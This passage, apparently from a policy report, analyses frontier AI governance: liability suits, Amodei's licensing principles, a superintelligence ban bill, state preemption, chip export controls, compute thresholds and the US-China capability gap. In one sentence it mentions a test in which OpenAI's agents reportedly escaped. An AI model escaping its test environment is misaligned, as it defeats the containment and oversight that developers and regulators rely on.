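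Liability makes a developer pay for some of the harm it causes, without requiring a regulator to know in advance which precautions are best. California is trying to apply this to frontier AI by suing OpenAI. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) argues that the public shouldn't have to pay for protection from OpenAI's unsafe experiments. Attorney General Rob Bonta claims that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers or interferes with the community. He also accuses the company of misleading the public (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

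California wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. That may be a fair complaint about the choice of defendant, but it also supports a rule that covers all the major laboratories.

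Lawsuits can take years and usually begin after the harm. Liability also protects too little against the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $15 billion, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. This supports Amodei's view that AI needs both liability and regulation.

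### Permission to train or release

In his essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed that federal law should rest on five principles, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out:

1. Companies assess the risks when they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as when they release it, and disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency or a licensed third party tests and audits the models. The authorities can block a model's release, training or internal use if its risks are unacceptable.
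3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
5. The authorities can block models that pass a capability threshold without meeting matching standards of safety and security.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that the fourth would delay superintelligence by about four months if the wait were 60 days.

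The principles go well beyond Amodei's June proposal, which would have let the government block the deployment of models that posed one of four kinds of risk. The principles also cover training and internal use, so they would apply to a test like the one in which OpenAI's agents escaped.

An agency's power to block AI models is weaker than a requirement that they get its approval. If the agency is short of staff or slow to decide, a model can go ahead unless it needs approval. Amodei's outline mostly describes a power to block, though its details would depend on the legislation. He bases it on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has to certify a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers.

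The FAA's record also shows how approval can fail. The agency let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, partly because they knew the aircraft best. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people, before the FAA grounded the type in March 2019. The agency had the power to stop the planes from flying, and it did so for 20 months, but it acted too late to prevent the crashes.

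AI regulators would probably know even less about what they were approving. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model will become. They fear that companies would carry on as before "but now with a stamp of approval", Common Dreams reports. This is a strong objection to relying on tests alone, but a weaker one to a rule that withholds permission when test results are uncertain. Such a rule would also hold back many harmless models.

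Amodei suggests that a qualified agency, such as the federal AI testing body CAISSI, should choose the capability thresholds, but he doesn't propose any values. Without them, it is hard to tell whether the fifth principle would block the next model or wouldn't block any models for years.

### Banning superintelligence

The Sanders-Casar bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would go furthest. It defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. After the pause in advanced development, new systems would need approval from a new federal agency before deployment. An individual who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison. The government could force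 a company to dissolve, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

Penalties this large would matter even to the richest developer, so the difficulty lies in defining which models are illegal. Existing models already match people at many tasks, so a strict regulator might conclude that some of them are illegal, while a lenient one might decide that none are as long as people remain better at something important. Developers also can't be sure what a model will be able to do before they train it. Because they could go to prison, most would probably stay well below the legal limit, which supporters of the bill would count as a benefit.

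Bans are easier to write when people can recognise what is forbidden. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). But the ban prohibits only one kind of harmful use, and companies remain free to build more capable models.

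The superintelligence bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The Democrats' victory in November improves its chances only somewhat, because its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January and President Trump, who has resisted calls for stronger oversight, can veto it. Based on Lau and colleagues' seat counts, overriding a veto would require every Democrat plus about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Any other AI bill that Trump vetoed would need the same votes.

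### Voluntary promises and the fight over state laws

The federal government has mostly asked for voluntary cooperation. In June 2026, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. On 29 September, he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

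An accord like this can help companies that would be careful if they trusted one another, because it sets a common standard and lets them see who has adopted it. It helps much less if each company would gain by hurrying no matter what its rivals did, because there is no fine for breaking it.

The administration has meanwhile tried to stop states from writing binding rules. When federal law overrides state law, it is called preemption. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

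States have responded differently. A Utah bill resembling SB 53 died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). After xAI and the Justice Department sued, Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). But Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law over the industry's objections.

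Members of Congress now disagree over whether a federal law should limit how strict state rules can be or set a minimum that states can exceed. A House draft in June would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from adding duties on transparency about risks, audits and incident reports. On 19 November, Trahan proposed letting stronger state laws stand. Amodei also wants federal law to set only a minimum in most areas.

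The technology industry's trade group, CCIA, estimates that preemption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how quickly people would adopt AI. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports a better argument from CCIA's head, Matt Schruers, that some state laws require websites to verify users' ages while others limit the personal data they could use to do it. A company can't resolve a conflict like this by following the strictest rule, as it usually can when one state requires incident reports within 15 days and another within three. So far, the differences between frontier safety laws have mostly been ones that following the strictest rule would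 resolve.

At the same event, Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI." If states can't act and Congress is deadlocked, a ceiling could leave nobody able to respond to a new danger.

### Objections to regulating the frontier

Regulation can protect the companies it is meant to restrain. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a developer with revenue of $50 billion spends 0.04% of it, while one with $500 million spends 4%. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, says that draft legislation from Anthropic would cover models trained with 10^25 FLOP, about 1% of the compute behind the newest ones. But according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework Anthropic published in June would apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in AI revenue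 or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A condition like that would exempt most small challengers.

Capture can also mean that the industry weakens a law, and the evidence for this is better. Charlie Bullock of the policy institute LawAI wrote on X that Anthropic had supported only one federal bill. According to Common Dreams, the bill was an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they threatened imminent catastrophe. Supporting that bill is hard to reconcile with Amodei's five principles. Bullock suggested that somebody write the bill Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

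Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, worries more about the regulator. Freedom Bunker reports his complaint that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. An administration could use this power to punish a company it disliked or favour one that supported it. In June, Amodei proposed safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and limited the power to specific risks. Courts could also review each decision. These protections matter more under the fifth principle, which would let officials block a model that posed no imminent danger.

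Delay also has drawbacks. Amodei notes that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through regulators, and he wants faster approval for medicines that AI helps to discover. Officials tend to get more blame for approving something harmful than for holding up something useful, so an AI agency might also become too cautious. Limiting the rules to frontier models would make delays less harmful, since people could keep using the models they already had.

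Hot Air argues that a last difficulty is that American rules would bind only American companies, while Chinese ones kept releasing models nearly as good. This overstates the limits of national law, since the EU already applies its rules to American companies that sell there. China also requires developers to pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public, though the assessment focuses heavily on political content. But no country can easily stop people from downloading a foreign model's weights, or regulate how a foreign company trains a model that it doesn't sell in that country. To address this, Amodei proposes combining domestic rules with export controls on chips.

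### Whether any rule has changed what developers do

There is little evidence that an AI law has made any developer train a frontier model more slowly or more safely. The laws are new, and most of their visible effects are documents, such as Anthropic's compliance framework for SB 53 and the incident reports that companies now send to regulators in Brussels. No regulator ordered the training pauses of 2026. They followed the companies' own failures, although the prospect of lawsuits may have contributed.

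Regulators have changed companies' conduct when they could withhold something the companies wanted. In March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy information, age checks and a way for Europeans to object to the use of their data in training. Google delayed the EU launch of its Bard chatbot by about two months while it dealt with an Irish regulator's privacy concerns. OpenAI also decided to leave its nonprofit in control after talks with two attorneys general who had legal power over its restructuring. Neither of the privacy cases seems to have slowed the development of better models.

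AI companies have influenced laws at least as often as laws have influenced them, as the changes to the California, New York and Colorado laws show. Bonta's lawsuit could provide clearer evidence of whether the law can change AI development, because he is asking a court to change how OpenAI develops and tests its models. If he wins, researchers should be able to compare OpenAI's testing before and after the order with that of competitors the order doesn't bind.

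## Chips and data centres as a point of control

A government that controls the supply of chips can restrain even developers outside its jurisdiction. Building a frontier model takes compute, data, algorithms and skilled people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is the easiest of these to govern.

Large amounts of compute are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, the leading AI chip of 2023, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, about as much as 20,000 American homes. Compute is also easy to withhold, because nobody can use a chip without owning it or renting time on it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. Unlike a researcher's talent, compute is easy to measure, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. Only a few companies can make the best chips.

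These advantages apply to large clusters, so controls on compute work better on training than on running a finished model. Running one copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips, so the controls can do little about a criminal who has stolen or downloaded the model.

### From lithography machines to data centres

Chip plants use lithography machines to print circuit patterns on silicon with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. Developing these machines took decades and billions of dollars. The Taiwanese company TSMC uses them to make most of the world's advanced AI chips, largely to Nvidia's designs. The chips go into data centres, whose owners use them or rent them out.

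| Stage | Main companies | What a government could control |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML | Sales and servicing of machines |
| Manufacturing | TSMC, with Samsung a distant second | Whose designs the plants accept |
| Chip design | Nvidia, with over 90% of the data-centre graphics chip market in Sastry and colleagues' figures | Who may buy the chips |
| Data centres | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, outside China | Who may rent chips, and how many |

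Withholding lithography machines has the most lasting effect, because a country may need many years to develop its own, but this doesn't affect the chips the country already has. Chip sales are quicker to stop, though chips are small enough to smuggle. A data-centre owner can cut off a customer within minutes, but only a government with authority over the owner can require this. No government controls the whole supply chain, so the United States needs Dutch and Taiwanese cooperation to restrict much of it.

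### Seeing who trains what

A registry would record who owns each AI chip. The manufacturer would give every chip an identity that is hard to forge, and buyers and sellers would report each transfer. If a company had bought 10,000 chips and an auditor found only 7,000 in its data centre, the company would have to account for the other 3,000. Making unregistered chips in secret would be difficult because few plants can make them. No international registry exists yet.

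Chips could also help prove their location. In one possible design, a trusted server sends a chip a question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 5 milliseconds must come from within 750 kilometres, which is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen. But a chip in Malaysia would pass this test even if a Chinese company were renting it. Location trackers were still a proposal in early December 2026, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

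Satellite images, building permits and electricity use can reveal a large data centre, unless its owner hides it underground or inside another industrial site. These sources don't reveal what the computers are doing, and most large data centres mainly do ordinary work such as storing files. Finding out what a data centre is used for requires looking inside or getting the information from the owner.

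President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required American developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and owners of very large clusters to report the clusters' location and capacity. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU still requires developers to notify it of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

A data-centre owner already knows how many chips each customer uses, because it bills for them. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days and each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The total is about 10^24 FLOP, so the owner can tell from the bill alone that the customer didn't train a 10^26 FLOP model there. But a customer could split a training run among several providers, so a regulator would have to add up the bills.

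Checking what type of work a cluster is doing is harder. A cluster that serves users exchanges constant traffic with the internet, while one that trains a model mostly reads data stored nearby. Reinforcement learning blurs this difference because the model produces huge numbers of practice answers during training. Researchers have also proposed chips that keep a tamper-resistant log, which a developer could show to inspectors without revealing its methods. These techniques are immature, so an embedded evaluator who can read a company's own logs is more practical for now.

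Better information about rivals can reduce the pressure to race. In the late 1950s, exaggerated American estimates of the Soviet missile force created political pressure to build more American missiles. But a government office that knew the details of every large training run would be a prime target for spies, and a leak could help other developers catch up.

### Denying chips to China

The United States has used control over chips mainly to hold back China, and its policy has changed direction several times.

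| Date | Change in US policy |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Bans sales to China of the chips most useful for AI, and restricts advanced chipmaking equipment |
| October 2023 | Extends the ban to weaker chips that Nvidia had designed for Chinese buyers |
| January 2025 | Issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide but never took effect in practice |
| April 2025 | Halts sales of the H20, another chip that Nvidia had designed to meet the limits |
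| July 2025 | Allows H20 sales again |
| January 2026 | Begins considering sales of the more powerful H200 case by case |
| November 2026 | Restricts the renting of chips abroad to Chinese companies |

Trump announced in December 2025 that the US would allow Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) describes the chip as about 18 months behind Nvidia's best. Exporters had to certify that American buyers had enough supply and have each product tested in the United States before shipping it, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified* (2026).

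In July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Chinese officials had reportedly told some companies that they would approve purchases only in special circumstances, because the officials wanted the companies to use Chinese chips. By November, Nvidia had stopped selling H200s to China.

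Chinese companies have also obtained American computing power through smuggling. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had illegally exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

Renting chips was easier because they never had to enter China. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the computing capacity to large Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026).

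The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, is meant to end this. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese company access to a significant volume of compute. It also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion.

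The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H200s. At 40% of their peak speed, these chips could perform slightly less than 10^25 FLOP in a year. A training run of 10^27 FLOP, roughly the size of the newest ones, would take about a century.

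Linked data centres that share work count together towards the limit, so a company can't avoid it by spreading one training run across several sites. Exporters are also expected to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers' ownership, which gives the government some of the information a registry would. But data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, so the rule's effect won't be clear until 2027.

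Enforcement also depends on which officials are in charge. The Commerce Department normally drafts these rules, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote this one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department had spent months pushing for action while Commerce stood in the way.

### The bills before Congress

Three bills would tighten the controls further. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more say over exports of advanced chips, the Chip Security Act would target smuggling, and the Match Act would press American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). ASML, which makes this equipment, could lose substantial sales under the Match Act, since it expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026.

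Nvidia had helped defeat a similar measure in 2025. The politics changed after reports that American intelligence officials suspected a former Megaspeed executive close to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, of being a Chinese intelligence asset. China's government called the allegations unfounded. Lau and colleagues recount that Huang resigned on 12 November and that Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied it.

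Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach the bills to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The bills had already been in progress for months when the scandal made them much harder to oppose.

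### Whether the controls worked

The best evidence that the controls worked is the difference in compute. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Chinese companies are also willing to smuggle chips or rent them overseas, which suggests that domestic chips don't meet their needs. However, the controls probably don't account for the whole difference, because American companies also spend far more on data centres.

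The argument that the controls backfired rests on China's progress in making its own chips. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman says Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. He compares the controls to a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertised this as an advantage.

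The satellite case is a good warning, but European companies could already build satellites in 1998, whereas no company except ASML can yet sell an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. Huawei's figures are also based on the number of chips, not computing power. China was pursuing self-sufficiency long before October 2022, and Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy H200s suggests that it would keep doing so even if the United States lifted every restriction. Still, the controls gave Chinese buyers a strong reason to support domestic suppliers, and repeated changes in American policy made Nvidia an unreliable supplier even when sales were legal.

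Both sides could be right about different periods. The controls may leave Chinese developers short of compute for several years and later help China build a stronger chip industry. People who expect the most dangerous AI within a few years should therefore value the controls more than people who expect it in twenty years.

The controls could also affect how carefully American companies build frontier AI. Amodei told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that lead on making its systems safe. The lead would improve safety only if American companies used the time that way, and export controls do not reduce the pressure they face from competing with one another.

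### How a compute threshold erodes

Any fixed limit on training compute becomes weaker as algorithms improve. If efficiency rises by a factor of g each year, the compute needed after t years to match a model that originally took 10^26 FLOP is

10^26 / g^t.

Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of recent progress corresponds to a g of 3. A g of 6 would mean progress about 1.6 times as fast. The table also shows how many H100s it would take to train the model in 100 days if each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

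| Years later | FLOP needed, g = 3 | H100s, g = 3 | FLOP needed, g = 6 | H100s, g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 | 10^26 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 9,600 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4,800 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,200 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 800 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 360 | 7.7 × 10^22 | 22 |

After two years at the faster rate, a Chinese company could train the model in a little over 100 days on the roughly 760 H200s it may rent without triggering the new American rule. After four years, anyone could do it with three ordinary servers, too few to detect by satellite. These figures assume that every developer knows the best methods and that the methods work equally well at small scale. Some methods work less well at small scale, so the erosion may be slower for developers outside the leading companies.

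Whether a regulator should raise or lower a threshold depends on what it is for. When Biden signed his order, no publicly known model had used 10^26 FLOP, but the newest models now use about ten times that. A regulator would therefore have to raise the threshold to watch only the most advanced models, but would have to lower it to catch every model above a certain level of danger.

Legislators could write a schedule into the law, such as cutting the threshold by two-thirds every year. But if they assumed a g of 3 and the true figure was 6, the threshold would be four times too high after two years and sixteen times too high after four. Letting an agency revise the threshold using recent evidence would be safer. The agency could also use compute only to decide which models to test, and base any restrictions on the test results.

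Lowering a threshold indefinitely would eventually bring universities and small businesses under rules meant for the largest companies. Sastry and colleagues accept that some dangerous capabilities will in time need so little compute that governing compute is no longer practical. A threshold can delay access to these capabilities, and they suggest using that time to develop defences on the largest clusters, for example against computer attacks and engineered diseases.

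### Capping how much anyone uses

Existing compute thresholds trigger duties such as testing and reporting. A cap would go further by forbidding developers to use more than a set amount of compute. No government has imposed one on AI training.

A cap on compute would slow progress but not stop it, because efficiency would keep improving. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models has doubled about every six months, or quadrupled each year. If efficiency also triples each year, the combined effect is equivalent to a twelvefold yearly increase in compute. On this measure, halving a developer's compute once would set it back only about three months. Freezing compute would leave the threefold gain from efficiency, so progress would continue at about 44% of its previous pace.

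The real slowdown would probably be greater, because researchers need compute to find more efficient methods. This is a reason to cap a company's total compute as well as the size of each training run. Otherwise, the company could use the chips freed by smaller training runs for more experiments.

### Pausing data centres for other reasons

Concerns about electricity and water led to some of the strongest limits on compute in 2026. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered a pause on connecting new data centres to the state's main grid until officials had audited them. He wanted to protect the grid and water supplies, and to keep households from paying for power lines that data centres needed.

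The pause had large gaps. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers* (2026) reports that the grid operator could stop only projects requesting at least 75 megawatts, and that the pause didn't cover sites with their own power plants. A data centre just below this size could hold about 50,000 H100s, more than enough for a 10^26 FLOP training run. On 21 September, Abbott partly closed these gaps by telling the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres. Activists soon noticed that some construction permits were still being approved.

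Abbott lost his bid for re-election on 3 November, and the agency then resumed its reviews, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that one of the first permits went to a $24 billion SpaceX project. Abbott's successor, Gina Hinojosa, takes office in January and has promised a new moratorium until legislators pass stricter rules.

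It is unclear whether the pause delayed any AI model. *Data Centers Can Lower Your Electric Bill*, by Life:Powered, a group that favours building data centres, says that requests to connect to the Texas grid exceed 474 gigawatts, about 90% of them from data centres. Only about 3.4 gigawatts of data centres now operate in the state, and developers plan about 29 gigawatts more. Most of the projects behind these requests would therefore probably not have been built even without the pause. Developers can also build elsewhere, though opposition is spreading. In September, officials in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, also voted to pause new applications, according to DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* (2026).

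These pauses can slow AI, but they are poorly aimed at making it safer. They treat a data centre that streams films the same as one that trains a frontier model. A company can also satisfy the objections by paying for its own power plant and using less water, without making its models any safer. But local opposition can win support from people who have never thought about AI risk, and it doesn't depend on Congress or an agreement with China.

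Companies may accept a confidential compute registry much more readily than a public one, judging by the Texas audit. Officials asked more than 400 projects about their energy and water use, and 95% replied. When officials then asked for permission to publish each project's answers and location, only six had agreed by 3 December, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026).

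## Slowing down when a rival country may not

The most common objection to slowing AI development in the United States is that China would take the lead. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", as Rodriguez reports in *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Whether he is right depends on how much of the lead a slowdown would use up, and on whether Chinese companies could progress as quickly with fewer new American models to learn from.

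### The size of the gap

Epoch AI finds that American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed them by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Epoch estimates the gap by comparing a Chinese model's release date with the date an American model reached the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 at its release on 1 December 2025, and OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 in April, seven and a half months earlier. The error ranges of the two scores overlap, so the lag is approximate.

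Other estimates are similar. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* puts the gap at three to six months, and the Council on Foreign Relations puts it at six to eight. Some evidence suggests the gap is shrinking. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put the best Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. But a single strong release can exaggerate the change. Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 but had fallen to ninth by mid-September because American companies had released newer models.

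Release dates probably understate the American lead. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier*, distinguishes two meanings of "months behind". The usual one is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The other is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The second matters more for a slowdown, but it is a forecast. It could be much longer than the first if the follower depends on the leader's help.

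### What China gains by following

ChinaTalk says Chinese AI companies benefit from trailing American ones, and calls this "drafting", after the way cyclists save effort by riding close behind another rider. The best-known form is distillation, which means prompting one model to produce outputs and using them to train another (Toner, 2026). Anthropic reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its models. By September it was reporting more than 180 million messages, collected by five Chinese companies in five months. China denies taking capabilities from American models.

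Distillation saves the follower a lot of expensive trial and error by letting it train on the leader's successful attempts. According to Hindustan Times, American developers now spend more than half of their compute on techniques related to reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples produced by its own most powerful model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. This shows that distillation can work well, but it doesn't measure how much Chinese companies have gained from American models.

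The benefits also spread. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, says that once one Chinese company has absorbed a capability, others can distil it from that company's model. Followers can also buy training data that has become cheaper, hire people who know the leader's methods, or learn that something is possible. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

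ChinaTalk relies on the think tank IFP for the size of the effect. IFP estimates that the American labs' 16-fold advantage in compute should give them a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation shortens China's lag by about 6.5 months. The 13-month estimate is consistent with the growth rates in the previous section. If compute and efficiency together improve 12-fold each year, a 16-fold advantage gives a lead of log(16)/log(12) years, or 13.4 months.

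The remaining 6.5 months are close to Epoch's average lag of seven, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks, because researchers can observe the lag but have to estimate both the value of the compute and the effect of distillation. If the compute were worth ten months and distillation recovered three, that would fit the lag too. The AI Futures Project uses a fivefold American advantage and a lag of three to six months. At IFP's rate, a fivefold advantage is worth about 7.5 months, so China would be recovering only 1.5 to 4.5 months. The two compute figures aren't directly comparable, since IFP counts the leading laboratories and the AI Futures Project compares the countries. War on the Rocks also warns that it would be hard to say precisely how much of China's progress comes from distillation.

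American companies are trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says that hiding its models' reasoning and detecting suspicious accounts has reduced the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects them to find ways around these measures. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign addresses, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Developers who use Claude to write software can also still see the actions it takes, such as which files it edits, and run the code to check whether they worked. ChinaTalk suggests this is why Chinese companies have relied on distillation most in coding, where they are also closest to the Americans. A model needs coding ability to hack other systems or help build its successor, so the average gap between American and Chinese models may be larger than the gap in the capabilities that worry people most.

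### Giving up compute

ChinaTalk considers two ways the United States could slow down alone. The government could restrict what companies use to develop models, such as compute or AI research assistants, or it could make companies hold finished models back for longer.

Sixteen is four doublings, so if 16 times as much compute is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth 13/4, or 3.25 months. For any ratio R between American and Chinese compute, the lead in months is

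L = 3.25 × log₂ R.

If American laboratories gave up half their compute, R would fall to 8 and the compute-based lead to 9.75 months. Drafting shortens the lead further, but nobody knows whether it does so by a fixed number of months or by a fixed share, so the table shows both cases.

| Compute the US keeps | Compute-based lead | Lead if drafting is worth 6.5 months | Lead if drafting recovers half |
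|---|---|---|---|
| All | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 9.75 months | 3.25 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 6.5 months | None | 3.25 months |
| An eighth | 3.25 months | None | 1.6 months |

The column with a fixed 6.5 months is probably too pessimistic for large cuts, because a follower has less to copy as it nears the leader and can't overtake it by copying alone.

These figures assume that Chinese compute stays the same, that each halving shortens the American lead by the same number of months, and that the cut happens once, after which both countries' compute grows at equal rates. A freeze would reduce the lead much more. If American laboratories stopped adding compute while Chinese ones quadrupled theirs each year, the 16-fold advantage would shrink to fourfold after a year and disappear after two. Export controls might prevent Chinese compute from growing that fast,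 so how much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down depends partly on how well the controls work.

AI systems now do some of the research, and a laboratory with half the chips can run fewer of them. This could slow its progress every year, in addition to the one-off loss. If its progress were only a fifth slower, it would lose another 2.4 months each year. An estimate of the delay based on past progress would miss most of this effect.

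If giving up half of all compute sets progress back by only about three months, supporters of a slowdown would gain only about three months for safety research. A country also cannot delay its own frontier by much more than its lead without losing that lead. IFP estimates that China, on its own compute, would reach today's American frontier in about 13 months. With continued help from drafting, it might need only about seven. The United States could therefore delay a given capability by about seven to 13 months before China got there first. Even a 13-month lead would cover little more than the first year of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped to gain.

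Sacks is therefore right that the lead is short, but a month of American delay doesn't necessarily bring China a month closer. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate on its own and probably stay ahead, which is reasonable for modest restrictions but doubtful for a long halt. American companies would lose some revenue, though much of it might not go to China. Rodriguez notes that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

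### Holding finished models back

A release delay doesn't slow the developer's own research, but it does deprive followers of something to copy.

Suppose an American company finishes a model on 1 January and would normally release it at once, and a Chinese company matches it on 1 August. If the American company has to wait six months, it releases the model on 1 July instead.

| How much of the delay reaches the follower | Chinese model matches it | Months after completion | Months after release |
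|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 August | 7 | 1 |
| Half | 1 November | 10 | 4 |
| All | 1 February | 13 | 7 |

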